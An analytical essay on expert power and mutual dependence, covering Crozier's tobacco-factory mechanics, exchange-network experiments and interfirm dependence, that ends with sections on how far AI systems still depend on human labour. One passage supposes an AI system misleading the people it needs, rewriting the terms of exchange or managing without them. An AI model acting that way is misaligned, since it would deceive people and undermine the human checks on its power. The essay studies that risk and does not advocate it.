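The agents in Blau's study could judge an expert's advice because they did the same job. The women who ran the machines in France's state tobacco factories could not judge the mechanics' repairs in this way. If a repair took two hours, they could not easily tell whether the fault was difficult or the mechanic was working slowly. In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of a book he published in French in 1963, the sociologist Michel Crozier used these factories to explain how a group low in the hierarchy can come to dominate a workplace. He disguised the company as the "Industrial Monopoly". Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, dates the start of the survey to 1956.

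*Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on the research, describes workshops with 60 to 120 production workers, most of them women, and about a dozen maintenance men. Each mechanic usually had sole charge of three machines. He answered to the factory's technical engineer, so the supervisor who ran the workshop could not give him orders. Rules settled almost everything else. Seniority decided who moved to which post, and jobs were secure.

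Rules could not determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. If the repair took less than an hour and a half, the machine's crew had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. If it took longer, they might have to move to dull, worse-paid work in an annexe. The crew therefore depended heavily on the mechanic's speed, which they could not control.

### How the mechanics kept their monopoly

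Crozier and his team found no written instructions for adjusting or repairing the machines in any of the three factories they studied closely. Head office had such manuals, but the mechanics had got them out of the workshops. The mechanics never explained a repair, and the one thing they would not forgive was an operator adjusting her own machine. New mechanics learned the settings slowly from older colleagues. Younger men who had worked elsewhere in industry found this hard but went along with it. One competent supervisor had a poor opinion of a mechanic and was plainly right, but he could not get a hearing.

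The mechanics were skilled, but they had also made themselves harder to replace. In Emerson's terms, they had reduced the availability of what they supplied.

Crozier asked 92 production workers whether the mechanics tried to repair a stopped machine as fast as possible. A third said the mechanics did what they could, 55 per cent said it depended on the mechanic, and 12 per cent said the mechanics did not do what they should. Yet three-quarters of the women in the production workshops said they got on well with their own mechanic. Only 5 per cent of operators, who dealt with the mechanics constantly, gave the harshest answer about repairs, against 25 per cent of the other workers (the women who collected the finished product and the men who loaded the machines). Crozier thought the operators were holding back criticism, because they complained more than the others about the technical service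 as a whole and about their workload. That seems plausible, although the comparison covers only 58 people and the gap amounts to a handful of answers.

The mechanics also had more power than the supervisors. Nearly half of the mechanics questioned the supervisors' competence. When Crozier asked the supervisors whether the mechanics interfered with their authority, only 17 per cent said yes, but more than a third refused to answer. Most supervisors had settled for doing their paperwork and caring as little as possible. The mechanics' position affected the research too. In the first factory, the researchers spent their preparatory fortnight mainly with the production workers, and the offended mechanics boycotted the survey until it had succeeded elsewhere.

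Crozier concluded that people have power when others cannot predict what they will do and have to live with the result. This is close to Emerson's view, but it draws attention to the surrounding rules. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the English version of a later chapter, he writes that "the more narrowly the organization is regulated, the greater the independence of the experts", so long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules. The Monopoly had spent decades removing personal discretion from its workshops, which left the mechanics with almost all the discretion that remained.

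### Where the mechanics' power stopped

Crozier explicitly denied that the mechanics ran the factories. They could make an operator wait, but they did not decide her wages or post. They always came when she called and repaired the machine competently, and about half of the mechanics said they often gave the women advice.

The unions explain some of this restraint. Three-quarters of the production workers paid dues to one of two unions, and mechanics held the responsible posts in both. A strike was sure to succeed with the mechanics' support and would probably fail without it, so the women had a strong reason to put up with them. The alliance had also won the seniority rules that protected everyone from the supervisors. The mechanics needed the alliance too, because leading a union is worth little without members. Each group also suspected that an all-out attack on another group's privileges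 would endanger its own.

The women also showed their resentment. Operators stayed polite because they had to work with the mechanics, while workers with less contact complained more openly. The mechanics noticed the hostility, and neither side could expect to escape it, because people stayed in these jobs for life and could not move between job categories.

The mechanics lost at least one clear contest. Head office wanted each of them to look after three machines instead of two, and they gave in after resisting for a long time. Crozier argues that they lost because everyone knew they did not have enough to do, and because even a protected group finds it hard to defy the common idea of a fair day's work. Neither side's dependence had obviously changed. Emerson's equations would not have predicted this outcome, though they don't rule it out.

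### Power without rank

The mechanics were skilled men, but David Mechanic (1962) argued in *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* that people with much less training can have a similar hold over their superiors by controlling access to information, to other people, or to equipment and money. For example, a university secretary who orders supplies and schedules classes can delay the orders of a professor she dislikes or schedule his class for eight in the morning.

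Mechanic's most detailed example came from Thomas Scheff's research in a mental hospital. The doctors stayed on a ward for only a short time and had little interest in its administration. They let the ward attendants take over some of their duties, and in return the attendants gained a larger say in decisions about patients. If a doctor broke the arrangement, the attendants could withhold information from him and stop shielding him from a ward full of patients who wanted his attention.

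Much of the power Mechanic described comes from other people's reluctance to spend time on dull work, rather than from their ignorance. A doctor could have read the ward records himself, and a professor can fill in an order form. Superiors can take the work back, but then they have to do it, and Emerson's measure of dependence already includes that effort.

Mechanic also proposed that people who are hard to replace will have more power, other things being equal. His article illustrated its hypotheses with other people's studies but did not test them. It is useful mainly for showing that a convenient position can give someone power even without great expertise.

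### Why some departments have more power than others

The sociologist Charles Perrow complained that researchers were so interested in power between individuals that they had neglected power between departments. *Power within organizations* (2012) quotes him pointing out that a firm divides its tasks among a few large units, such as sales and production, which are unlikely to be equally powerful. He surveyed managers in twelve industrial firms, and in all but one firm they ranked sales as the most powerful department.

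In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues drew on Emerson and Crozier to offer a general explanation of departments' power. They traced it to the division of labour, which makes each department depend on the others to varying degrees. A department gains power if it copes with uncertainty for the others, if the organisation would struggle to get the same work done another way, and if its work is central.

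To gain power, a department must cope with uncertainty for others, not just face it. When a brewery's orders fluctuate wildly, its sales department does nothing for the brewers by passing each fluctuation on to them. It copes if it signs pubs to long contracts, forecasts demand accurately, or quickly finds new buyers when an old one leaves. The other departments can then plan their work, and they come to rely on sales to make that possible.

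Hickson and his co-authors divided centrality into two parts. Pervasiveness is how widely a department's work connects with the work of others, and immediacy is how quickly and severely the organisation's output would suffer if the department stopped. The brewery's accountants deal with everyone, so their work is pervasive, but its immediacy is low because the brewery could keep supplying beer for weeks without them. If the brewers walked out, the pubs would soon run short of beer.

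The conditions are supposed to work together. A department should gain little power from coping well with a minor problem, or from coping with a serious one if an outside contractor could quickly replace it. Crozier's mechanics met all the conditions, since they dealt with the main uncertainty left in the workshop, nobody else knew the settings, and a stopped machine produced nothing.

Hinings, Hickson and colleagues (1974), in *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power*, ran the first test of the theory in seven manufacturing organisations: five breweries and two divisions of a container company. They compared the engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments in each, 28 cases in all. They used questionnaires and interviews to measure the theory's conditions for power. To measure power itself, they asked how much influence people thought each department had over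 a range of issues, and also looked at its formal authority and its part in making decisions.

Coping with uncertainty predicted a department's power best, followed by immediacy, being hard to replace, and pervasiveness. The most powerful departments tended to score highly on all four. These results broadly support the theory, and the weak effect of pervasiveness suggests that being involved in many other departments' work gives a department less power than being able to stop production.

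Twenty-eight departments is a small sample, and those in the same brewery were not independent of one another. Much of the evidence was also managers' opinions. A manager who thinks marketing matters most may well rate it highly for both influence and coping with uncertainty, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version, in which the conditions give a unit power to the extent that it actually controls the contingencies.

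It is also hard to say which way the causation runs. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory was open to a criticism others had made of earlier theories of organisation, that they neglected how people gain and use power. The mechanics in the tobacco factories were powerful because nobody could replace them, but this was partly because they had been powerful enough to get rid of the manuals. A survey taken at a single time would record both facts but could not show which came first.

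The theory estimates a unit's power in Emerson's sense, by how much other departments depend on it. It largely omits what the unit's members need in return, and this omission matters more here than the previous one. Two engineering departments could get identical scores even if people in one could leave tomorrow and people in the other had nowhere else to go.

### Lawyers who need their clients

Lawyers are useful for studying the effect of reciprocal need because members of the same profession serve very different clients. John Heinz and Edward Laumann interviewed 777 Chicago lawyers in 1975 for their book *Chicago Lawyers* (1982). They found the profession split into two "hemispheres", one serving corporations and other large organisations and the other serving individuals and small businesses. Few lawyers worked much in both. Those in the corporate hemisphere had usually attended more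 prestigious law schools, and their fields were more highly regarded within the profession.

Heinz and Laumann concluded that more eminent lawyers had less control over their clients. The familiar picture of a professional who tells a worried client what to do fitted lawyers who handled divorces and injury claims better than those who worked for banks.

Suppose a divorce lawyer has 150 clients a year and a corporate law firm gets a quarter of its fees from one bank. If a divorce client leaves, the lawyer loses less than one per cent of her business, and that client probably would not have come back anyway. If the bank leaves, the firm may have to dismiss people. The bank may need legal advice as badly as the divorce client does, but its lawyers also need the bank, so they listen when it tells them what it wants.

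But the bank can also hire a different firm, and it probably employs its own lawyers who can judge the work. The person getting divorced may never have hired a lawyer before. Experiments on exchange networks can vary one of these conditions while holding the others constant, but a survey of working lawyers cannot. The Chicago study therefore shows that expertise does not guarantee control over a client. Its results are consistent with mutual need being a large part of the reason, but the study doesn't measure how much mutual need contributes.

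Heinz and Laumann returned to the question with Robert Nelson and Rebecca Sandefur in *Urban Lawyers* (2005), which draws on interviews with 787 Chicago lawyers in 1994 and 1995. The share of lawyers' effort going to corporate clients had risen from a little over half to more than three-fifths, while the share going to individuals and small businesses had fallen from about 40 per cent to under 30. Lawyers had become more specialised, so the old hemispheres had broken up into smaller clusters of fields, but work for corporations and for individuals remained largely separate. Corporate law firms had also grown much bigger.

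Corporations had meanwhile come to rely more on their own legal departments and to spread the rest of their work among several firms. This would have strengthened the corporations' position even if each firm had needed them no more than before. The typical income of solo lawyers, who mostly served individuals, fell after adjusting for inflation. Their power over each client had not made them prosperous, presumably because the next client had plenty of other lawyers to choose from.

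### Three different limits

The engineer in the forty-person firm, whose payroll software nobody else understands, could lose power to her manager in several ways. She might take on a mortgage and need her salary more. The firm might hire a second engineer and give him time to learn the system. Or it might have her write out the procedures so clearly that a clerk could follow them. Each of these limits on an expert's power would let her manager be firmer with her, but they depend on different conditions and fail in different circumstances.

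The mortgage, like the vet's study of the farmer's herd, makes the need mutual without reducing the expert's power. Heinz and Laumann's corporate lawyers are the best evidence for this limit, and the tobacco mechanics' need for union members adds some support. The limit protects only people who have what the expert wants, as the bank did and the person getting divorced did not.

Hiring a second engineer directly reduces the first one's power, unless the two stick together. The number of experts is a poor guide to whether they compete. Each tobacco workshop had a dozen mechanics who could have competed by offering quicker repairs or explaining the machines, but none of them did. Other evidence supports the idea that experts have less power when people have alternatives to them. Hinings and colleagues found that departments had more power when they were hard to replace, and Chicago's corporations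 spread their work among firms. In Blau's advice study, agents who could consult one another asked the best experts for less advice. Competition also helps clients whom no expert particularly needs. A person seeking a divorce can benefit from a choice of lawyers even if none of them would miss the fee.

Written procedures reduce the need for experts by making them easier to replace. Hickson and colleagues therefore expected such routines to reduce a department's power, but the 1974 test compared departments at one time and did not track any of them as routines were introduced. Crozier argued that experts' successes generally undermine them, because once they understand a problem well enough to write rules for it, other people can apply the rules. He pointed to the specialists who had risen in turn to the top of companies, from financial experts to production engineers and then marketing people,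 as each kind of problem became urgent and was then brought under control.

French industry was trying to do this to maintenance while the tobacco mechanics were guarding their secrets. Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* describes how maintenance engineers from leading firms met in 1949 and 1950 to develop a more systematic approach. Their departments were so busy with breakdowns that they had no time to prevent them, which led to more breakdowns. At first the engineers wanted to replace worn parts on a fixed timetable, but this proved too expensive for most machines, so they turned to regular inspections.

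An inspector carried a sheet that listed every point to check on a machine, with columns to mark whether each was sound, had been given a small repair or needed a larger one. The designers erred on the side of too much detail so that someone else could do the job when the usual man was away. They also attached the repair request forms to the sheet so that he could not leave it behind and work from memory.

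Repairs were harder to standardise, since every breakdown seemed different. The engineers argued that the same small operations, such as taking a part out and putting it back, recurred in many repairs. They created the job of maintenance planner. The planner estimated how long each repair should take and issued a numbered slip for it. A mechanic's pay depended on these slips, so he had good reason to refuse a foreman who told him to start a job without one.

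Chatzis relies largely on what the engineers wrote for one another, and their plans may have been less orderly in practice. Still, if firms could even partly plan and document repairs, the machines alone do not explain the secrecy in the tobacco workshops. Taking control of repairs can also put them at risk, as in a workshop Colmellere describes where managers used the repair of a device to restore their authority.

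Writing expertise down doesn't necessarily return power to the people who depended on it. The mechanic who loses his secrets may now depend on the planner, who decides how long his work should take. Crozier found a similar shift in a provincial government office. The technical experts' decisions had become routine, while a clerk with a very simple job dealt with the public, which was unpredictable and could damage the office's reputation. The clerk ended up with more bargaining power than the experts, and they tended to defer to him.

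Somebody also has to want the procedures written. The tobacco factories' technical engineers were well placed to write them, but they protected their mechanics' secrets and kept their own work just as vague. Crozier suggested that they would have behaved differently in a private company with open promotion. An ambitious engineer could have tried to become director by showing he could control maintenance, even though this would have destroyed his own group's power. The Monopoly's rules barred technical engineers from becoming directors, so they lacked this incentive.

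## Laboratory and field tests of one-sided and mutual dependence

The surveys of Chicago's lawyers could not isolate the effect of mutual need. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who needs whom before bargaining starts, then see how the participants divide the money.

Emerson ran experiments himself with the sociologist Karen Cook. In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), they objected that research on exchange had concentrated on isolated pairs, so they linked their participants into networks. According to *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), everyone had the same number of possible partners. All trades were equally valuable in the balanced networks, but in the unbalanced ones a trade with one central person was worth more than a trade between two of the others, so the others had more reason to trade with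 her than with one another.

In the balanced networks, the gap in earnings between the central person and the rest shrank until little remained, while in the unbalanced networks it persisted. The participants did not know their positions or how much power came with them, so those who did well cannot have planned to exploit their advantage.

People also held back from using all their power, both out of concern for fairness and because regular partners became attached to each other. When power was unequal, women formed stronger attachments than men. Cook and Emerson thought these attachments helped distinguish social exchange from the trade economists describe, in which buyers leave as soon as they get a better offer.

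### Why the person in the middle lost out

Cook and Emerson, with Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi, published another experiment in 1983, and Neuhofer and colleagues describe its design as the standard for many later ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to fixed positions in a network. Linked pairs could exchange offers to divide a fixed number of points, but got nothing from each other if time ran out before they agreed. Each person could complete only one trade per round. The researchers also restricted what participants knew about the network and one another's profits, so that a wish for equal shares would affect the bargaining less.

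The main trading links among the five participants formed a line. Suppose that Ann, Beth, Carol, Diane and Ellen stand in that order, and that each trade has 24 points to divide. Five people can make at most two trades in a round, so somebody always misses out. If Ann asks Beth for half the points and Beth trades with Carol instead, Ann earns nothing, because she has no other neighbour. Next time she offers Beth a better deal. Carol must then match Ann's offer or lose Beth, and she has the same problem with Diane, who can turn to Ellen. This weakens Carol's bargaining position, although a theory that equated power with being central would favour her.

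Profits moved towards the people in Beth's and Diane's positions, as power-dependence theory predicted. Carol had as many partners as they did, but each of her partners could deal instead with someone who badly needed them. A client with two possible suppliers may similarly get poor terms from both if each supplier has other clients who have no alternative.

People don't need to know the structure of the network for this to happen. Ann only has to notice that she keeps missing out, and Beth only has to notice that the offers are improving. Lawler and Yoon (1995), in *Structural Power and Emotional Processes in Negotiation*, count the 1983 study among those showing that a person's position affects the bargain whether or not anyone is aware of it.

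Cook and Yamagishi later developed a rule, which they called equi-dependence, for predicting how two people would divide their points. Under this rule, they settle on the division that gives each the same gain over dealing with her next-best partner. Suppose Beth could get 16 points elsewhere and Carol could get only 4. If they divide 24 points so that Beth gets 18 and Carol gets 6, each gets 2 more than she could elsewhere. If Beth holds out for 21, Carol gets only 3 and would do better to leave.

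Blau measures dependence by the gap to a person's second-best option. By that measure, Beth and Carol now depend on each other equally, yet Beth gets three times as much as Carol. Equal dependence therefore does not guarantee equal shares. It may only mean that the terms have already shifted so far in one side's favour that the other would lose little by taking its second-best option.

The equi-dependence rule predicts who will gain more from an exchange more reliably than it predicts how much they will gain. Yamagishi and Cook confirmed in 1993 that people in strong positions gained more than people in weak ones. But when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, equi-dependence came ninth. The top-ranked theory combined a measure of network position with the idea that people resist an offer less when they are likely to end up with no trade at all. Willer had helped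 develop that theory, so the ranking calls for some caution. Still, the work of Emerson's successors is probably not a reliable guide to exactly how much a powerful party will take.

Other experiments tested ways for the weak to improve their position. Cook and Gillmore let two weaker members of a three-person network form a coalition against the stronger one. The weaker members often did so, and did so more often when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the stronger person then divided the profits almost equally. Willer and two colleagues found that power differences shrank in larger networks as the number of links between people rose. Both results fit Emerson's account of balancing operations, although the experimenters had provided both the option to form a coalition and the additional links.

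These studies measure power by how people divide the profits, which shows who has the advantage more clearly than it shows how much power each side has over the other. In *The value of exchange*, Molm and colleagues found that a person's measured power over a partner rose with the value of what she could get from others, about as strongly as with the number of people she could turn to. In Emerson's terms, the partner's power over her had fallen instead.

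People also bargained explicitly in most of these experiments, and their agreements were binding. Experts often help without such an agreement, doing a favour without knowing whether the other person will return it. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports an experiment comparing the two forms of exchange. The researchers expected people to use their power less when they exchanged favours than when they struck bargains. The results supported their reasoning but only some of their specific predictions.

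### Power to punish

Emerson assumed that people who had a power advantage would use it. The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years testing whether this held for the power to harm as well as the power to withhold a benefit. Her participants could add to a partner's earnings or take money away, and they did so without agreeing on terms first. Her first five experiments compared equivalent arrangements of the two kinds of power.

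People seldom punished anyone, which surprised Molm more than any other result and was one of her most consistent findings. *The structural determination of power use*, a chapter of her book on the project (Molm, 1997), reports that this was true in every position in the network. Because people rarely used their power to punish, having it made little difference to who got what.

In Molm's explanation, people can use the power to reward without deciding to. A vet with plenty of other work spends more time at the racing stable because it pays well. The farmer sees less of her and offers more to get her back, even though she never decided to put pressure on him. Punishment, however, has to be deliberate. If the farmer wanted to punish the vet by spreading complaints about her, he would also have to time them so that she connected them with her failure to visit.

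He would also be taking a risk. Molm (1997), in *The effects of coercion*, says that fear of loss, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness kept people from using coercion. Participants who got little from the exchange had the most to gain from coercion, but even they rarely tried it, presumably because they did not want to lose the little they were getting.

When Molm removed the risk of retaliation, people used coercion more and it became more effective, so the restraint they had shown was at least partly caution rather than kindness. When she created conditions in which people would use an advantage in either kind of power, the power to punish affected the exchange as much as the power to reward did.

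This both weakens and protects someone who relies on an expert. A client who could hurt the expert may never dare to, and leverage has little effect if everyone expects it to go unused. But an expert who needs her clients has the same reason to hold back, and much of the protection that mutual need offers depends on this. If an expert needed nothing from her clients and they could not retaliate, her sense of fairness would be the only one of Molm's three restraints left.

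The effect of punishment outside the laboratory is less clear. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* cites Molm's work and several other experiments in which coercion or aggression discouraged aggression from others, but observational research suggests that aggression invites retaliation. One possible reason is that an experiment ends after a session, whereas someone hurt by a neighbour or colleague can wait for a chance to get even.

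### Whether needing each other makes people loyal

Molm's participants held back partly because they had something to lose. Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon thought mutual dependence might also give people a reason to care about the relationship itself. They predicted that people would become most committed when they needed each other a great deal and about equally.

In their first two studies, pairs of people represented organisations negotiating the price of a product. Each negotiator also had one alternative partner, who was likely to offer a worse deal. The pairs bargained in eight to ten episodes, each setting the terms for a year and allowing up to five rounds of offers. After several episodes, they could also give each other gifts. They learned how many gifts the other had given only after the experiment, so they could not use gifts as part of a hidden bargain.

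The first study compared equal with unequal power, and the second compared high with low mutual dependence. Pairs with equal power reached agreement more often, as did pairs who needed each other more. People who agreed more often reported feeling better, and those who felt better gave more gifts. Lawler and Yoon found little or no direct effect of dependence on giving once they accounted for how often people agreed and how they felt.

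Unequal pairs reached agreement less often than equal pairs, even though both sides lost when they failed to agree. Lawler and Yoon attribute this to disagreement about what would be fair. The stronger party tends to think its better alternatives entitle it to more, while the weaker one argues for equal shares, so they have to settle that dispute as well as the price.

Interest and excitement explained the gifts. These feelings rose with the number of agreements, and Lawler and Yoon interpret them as looking forward to more. Satisfaction, which depended mainly on how good the past deals had been, did not explain the gifts.

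Lawler and Yoon then ran three larger experiments, one for each kind of commitment. *Commitment in exchange relations* reports that their theory predicted who would stay despite an attractive alternative, who would give token gifts, and who would put money into a risky joint venture. According to the National Science Foundation, which funded the work, the plan was to assign 80 same-sex pairs to four conditions in each experiment, about 20 pairs per condition.

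In *Relational Cohesion Theory*, Lawler (2010) writes that later experiments support the same sequence in groups of three and in networks of four. He insists that dependence affects commitment only indirectly. If two people need each other but keep failing to agree, or agree without enjoying it, no commitment should follow.

The first step of this sequence has stronger support than the others. The researchers controlled how much each pair needed each other, so they could be fairly sure that this changed the number of agreements. They did not control how participants felt, and people who are generally cheerful may both report better moods and give more gifts, which would make the feelings look more important than they were. Giving a token gift is also very different from refusing to exploit someone when a lot of money is at stake.

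Lawler adds that people become attached to a relationship when they give everyone involved some credit for its successes. If they credit only themselves, repeated success should not strengthen their commitment. An engineer and a manager who together get a payroll system working may both see it as a joint achievement. An expert so much more capable than her client that he contributes almost nothing has less reason to see their successes as shared, even if she still needs his money.

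Commitment has a drawback for the weaker party too. Someone who stays with a supplier out of loyalty when a better one becomes available is not using the option to switch, which is one of the main protections against that supplier's power.

### Mergers and car parts

Firms bargain over much larger sums than participants in an experiment. The main theory of how firms handle their dependence on one another comes from *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), in which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations try to control whatever they depend on, for example by buying a supplier. In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (2005), Casciaro and Piskorski said that the theory had become "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research."

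One source of trouble was that the word "interdependence" covered both mutual dependence, the sum of two firms' need for each other, and power imbalance, the difference between their needs. Two firms that each score 5 for their need of the other have the same total as two that score 9 and 1. In the equal pair, both firms would gain by making their dealings more secure. In the unequal pair, the weaker firm would like a merger to free it from the other's terms, but the stronger firm profits from those terms and has little reason to give them up. Casciaro and Piskorski therefore measured mutual dependence and power imbalance separately.

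Separating mutual dependence from power imbalance showed that mutual dependence encouraged mergers, while imbalance hindered them. As Gulati and Sytch summarise the argument, both give the weaker firm a motive to merge, but mutual dependence also makes it better able to overcome the stronger firm's resistance. The weaker firms at the greatest disadvantage were therefore the least able to escape it by merging.

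The findings are about pairs of industries, so they do not establish that the companies that merged had depended on each other. Firms also merge to gain market share or save on tax. And we can learn little from mergers about how a powerful firm treats a dependent one while they remain separate, a situation closer to that of someone who relies on an expert.

The result may also depend on how researchers measure imbalance. In later research on mergers, Wu and colleagues follow Casciaro and Piskorski in dividing the stronger party's power by the weaker party's, whereas Emerson subtracted one from the other. The two methods can rank the same pairs differently.

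In *Dependence asymmetry and joint dependence in interorganizational relationships* (2007), Ranjay Gulati and Maxim Sytch studied continuing relationships between two large American car manufacturers and their suppliers. They interviewed 37 managers and purchasing agents in the industry, then analysed survey data on 151 manufacturer-supplier relationships.

Manufacturers got better results when they and their suppliers depended heavily on each other. Gulati and Sytch attributed this partly to closer joint work and better exchange of information. For example, a supplier that expects to still be making brake parts for the same firm in ten years has good reason to mention a design fault early, and the manufacturer is likely to listen because it needs that supplier.

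Sytch and Gulati (2008), writing for managers, agree with Piskorski and Casciaro that a large power advantage can leave even the stronger side worse off. For example, a manufacturer that takes 60 per cent of a £10 million gain shared with a supplier gets £6 million. If it uses its power to take 80 per cent, and the supplier responds by contributing less, so that the gain falls to £7 million, the manufacturer gets £5.6 million.

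This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that powerful parties will find restraint profitable, but 151 relationships in a single industry are limited evidence. The study measured how well the relationships performed for the manufacturer, so it does not show whether suppliers were better off. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a manufacturer that is pleased with a supplier will probably give it more business, which would increase their dependence on each other. And a manufacturer can lose by squeezing a supplier only if the supplier can withhold something valuable.

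### What the participants had in common

Molm argued that people who dismiss experiments as artificial or unrepresentative often misunderstand their role in building and testing theories. The five-person network experiment tested whether changing who can deal with whom changes who profits, and it did. It wasn't designed to measure how often people in Carol's position lose money in real life. Hasenour and Harrell credit the research tradition with "robust empirical backing", though most of its central experiments were done between 1978 and the early 2000s.

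The experimenters assigned positions at random so that differences in skill or charm would not explain the results. That was sensible, but differences in skill are why people worry about experts. Beth could get 18 points out of Carol because of her position in the network, but she could not convince Carol that 6 points were worth more than 12 or offer her a deal too complicated to understand. The car manufacturers and their suppliers were closer to real experts and clients, but both employed engineers who could test a brake part.

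No one could change the rules either. Beth could not cut Ann's link to her, give herself a second trade per round or simply take Carol's points. Even the weaker people could form a coalition only because Cook and Gillmore let them. Firms have more freedom because they can lobby for new laws, but neither a car maker nor its supplier could ignore contracts or seize the other's factory. Hasenour and Harrell mention algorithmic control among the things now changing how people exchange online. A ride-hailing company whose software decides which drivers see which passengers is a party to the exchange and also writes many of its rules.

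None of these experiments let a participant earn points alone. Even Beth, who had the best position in the network, earned nothing in a round if she refused every offer. The experiments give good reason to think that people's need for one another affects how they treat one another when they have similar abilities and the rules hold. They offer much less guidance about an AI system that could mislead the people it needed or change the terms on which it dealt with them, and almost none about one that could manage without them.

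## What AI systems need from people to keep running and growing

In 2026, no AI system could keep itself running without people, just as nobody in the exchange experiments could earn points alone. People replace its chips when they wear out, wire and cool the buildings that house them, and run the power stations. By Emerson's measure, AI's dependence on these people is determined partly by how easily machines could do their jobs, which differs greatly between office work and manual work.

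### Fewer people at desks, more on building sites

Much of what people do for AI systems is computer work they could do from home, such as writing code or planning experiments. AI is getting better at this kind of work very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields of digital work. An AI agent succeeds on a project if its result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

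The agents still fail on most of the projects, and freelance commissions are only a rough guide to the work an AI company needs. But *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Less prestigious computer work also goes into AI. WageIndicator's *The myth of automation* describes poorly paid data workers whose judgements help to improve the systems, including people who have checked search results for Google since 2007. Counts of the AI workforce can easily miss these workers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a job as AI development only if it needs specialised knowledge and contributes directly to building the systems.

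The need for builders is growing. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above the general construction trend since 2022, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The bank's June estimate was 212,000. These figures are estimates, not headcounts, and each job ends when the building is finished. Still, in November 2026, when American employers as a whole cut 6,000 jobs, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800.

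An AI company needs builders mainly to add computing power. Its existing data centres would keep running if all the builders stopped work for a month, but might not if the people who maintain the electricity grid did. Hickson and colleagues made a similar distinction when they asked how soon an organisation's output would suffer if one department stopped work.

### Power, buildings and repairs

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how much skilled labour it takes to build data centres and their power supply. Each megawatt of new data-centre capacity requires about 5 person-years, and each megawatt of new generating capacity about 6. A one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, or about 3,700 people working for three years. Electricians alone spend about 1,800 hours on each megawatt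 of an AI data centre. The study projects that the United States will need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030, depending on how long the building boom lasts.

These workers serve apprenticeships of four or five years, learning much about hazards and emergencies by watching older colleagues, many of whom will soon retire. The tobacco mechanics kept their knowledge scarce on purpose, whereas electricians' knowledge stays scarce because teaching pays so much less than site work. According to CSIS, an electrician with data-centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year on site but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as an instructor.

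A running data centre needs a steady supply of electricity and usually a lot of water. Cooling can take millions of gallons a day, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and the power stations that supply data centres use far more water than the centres themselves. Automatic controls adjust a power station's output from moment to moment, but people maintain the equipment and make the spare parts.

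Data centres also break down often. In a cluster of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), something fails every 15 to 18 minutes on average. A single failure can halt a training run and leave thousands of chips idle. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now divides the repair work between people and AI.

When monitoring software detects a problem, it takes the machine offline, and a set of tests runs for many hours. An AI model examines the results and a map of how the machine's parts connect. It then predicts which of the more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty and prescribes a repair. A technician makes the repair, which may only mean taking a part out and plugging it back in. The tests then run again. If the machine still fails after a certain number of rounds, expert technicians diagnose it themselves.

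Wen and colleagues report that the system cut downtime by 18.3 per cent on machines with GPUs and 16.1 per cent on those with Google's own AI chips. Google's engineers had previously relied on hand-written rules, which they had to rewrite for each new type of machine. The model learned from past repairs and faults that experts had labelled, and much of what it learns on one type of machine carries over to the next. Much like the French mechanic who worked from a planner's numbered slip, the technician still does the repair but no longer makes the diagnosis in routine cases.

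Robots may take over some of the manual work too. Meta is testing machines that swap cables and restart servers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*). One worker fears that robots could replace 80 per cent of the human workload, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. That figure is one person's guess, and the tasks Meta is testing are among the simpler jobs.

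Plans for data centres in orbit give a better idea of how hard the rest would be, because their designers have strong reasons to avoid sending technicians. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows for 323 to 349 standard replacement operations per megawatt each year, or nearly one a day. Robots would do the routine ones, some under human supervision. According to the study, engineers still have to develop robots that can rescue other robots. At gigawatt scale, the plan also includes repair facilities and technical staff.

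### Chips and the people who know how to make them

A GPU lasts about five to seven years, according to a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. If chip production stopped, existing AI systems would gradually stop running over several years as their chips failed. If a data centre's chips all lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would have failed three years after the last delivery.

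Replacing AI chips takes a supply chain with only a few important companies at each step. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the main bottleneck in making advanced ones. The journalist Timothy B. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip factories, and that people are there largely to deal with faults. Much of what these workers know may not be written down. For example, one engineer might know that a certain machine needs certain settings to avoid a particular problem.

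Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His estimate is a guess, but AI Impacts similarly reports that other organisations have found this local expertise difficult to copy.

The materials for chips come from many places. Globaia has mapped about 400 sites in the AI production chain, including mines, factories and research offices. One is Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town known for its very pure quartz. Some large mines elsewhere already use driverless lorries, but people still maintain the equipment and do the work the machines cannot.

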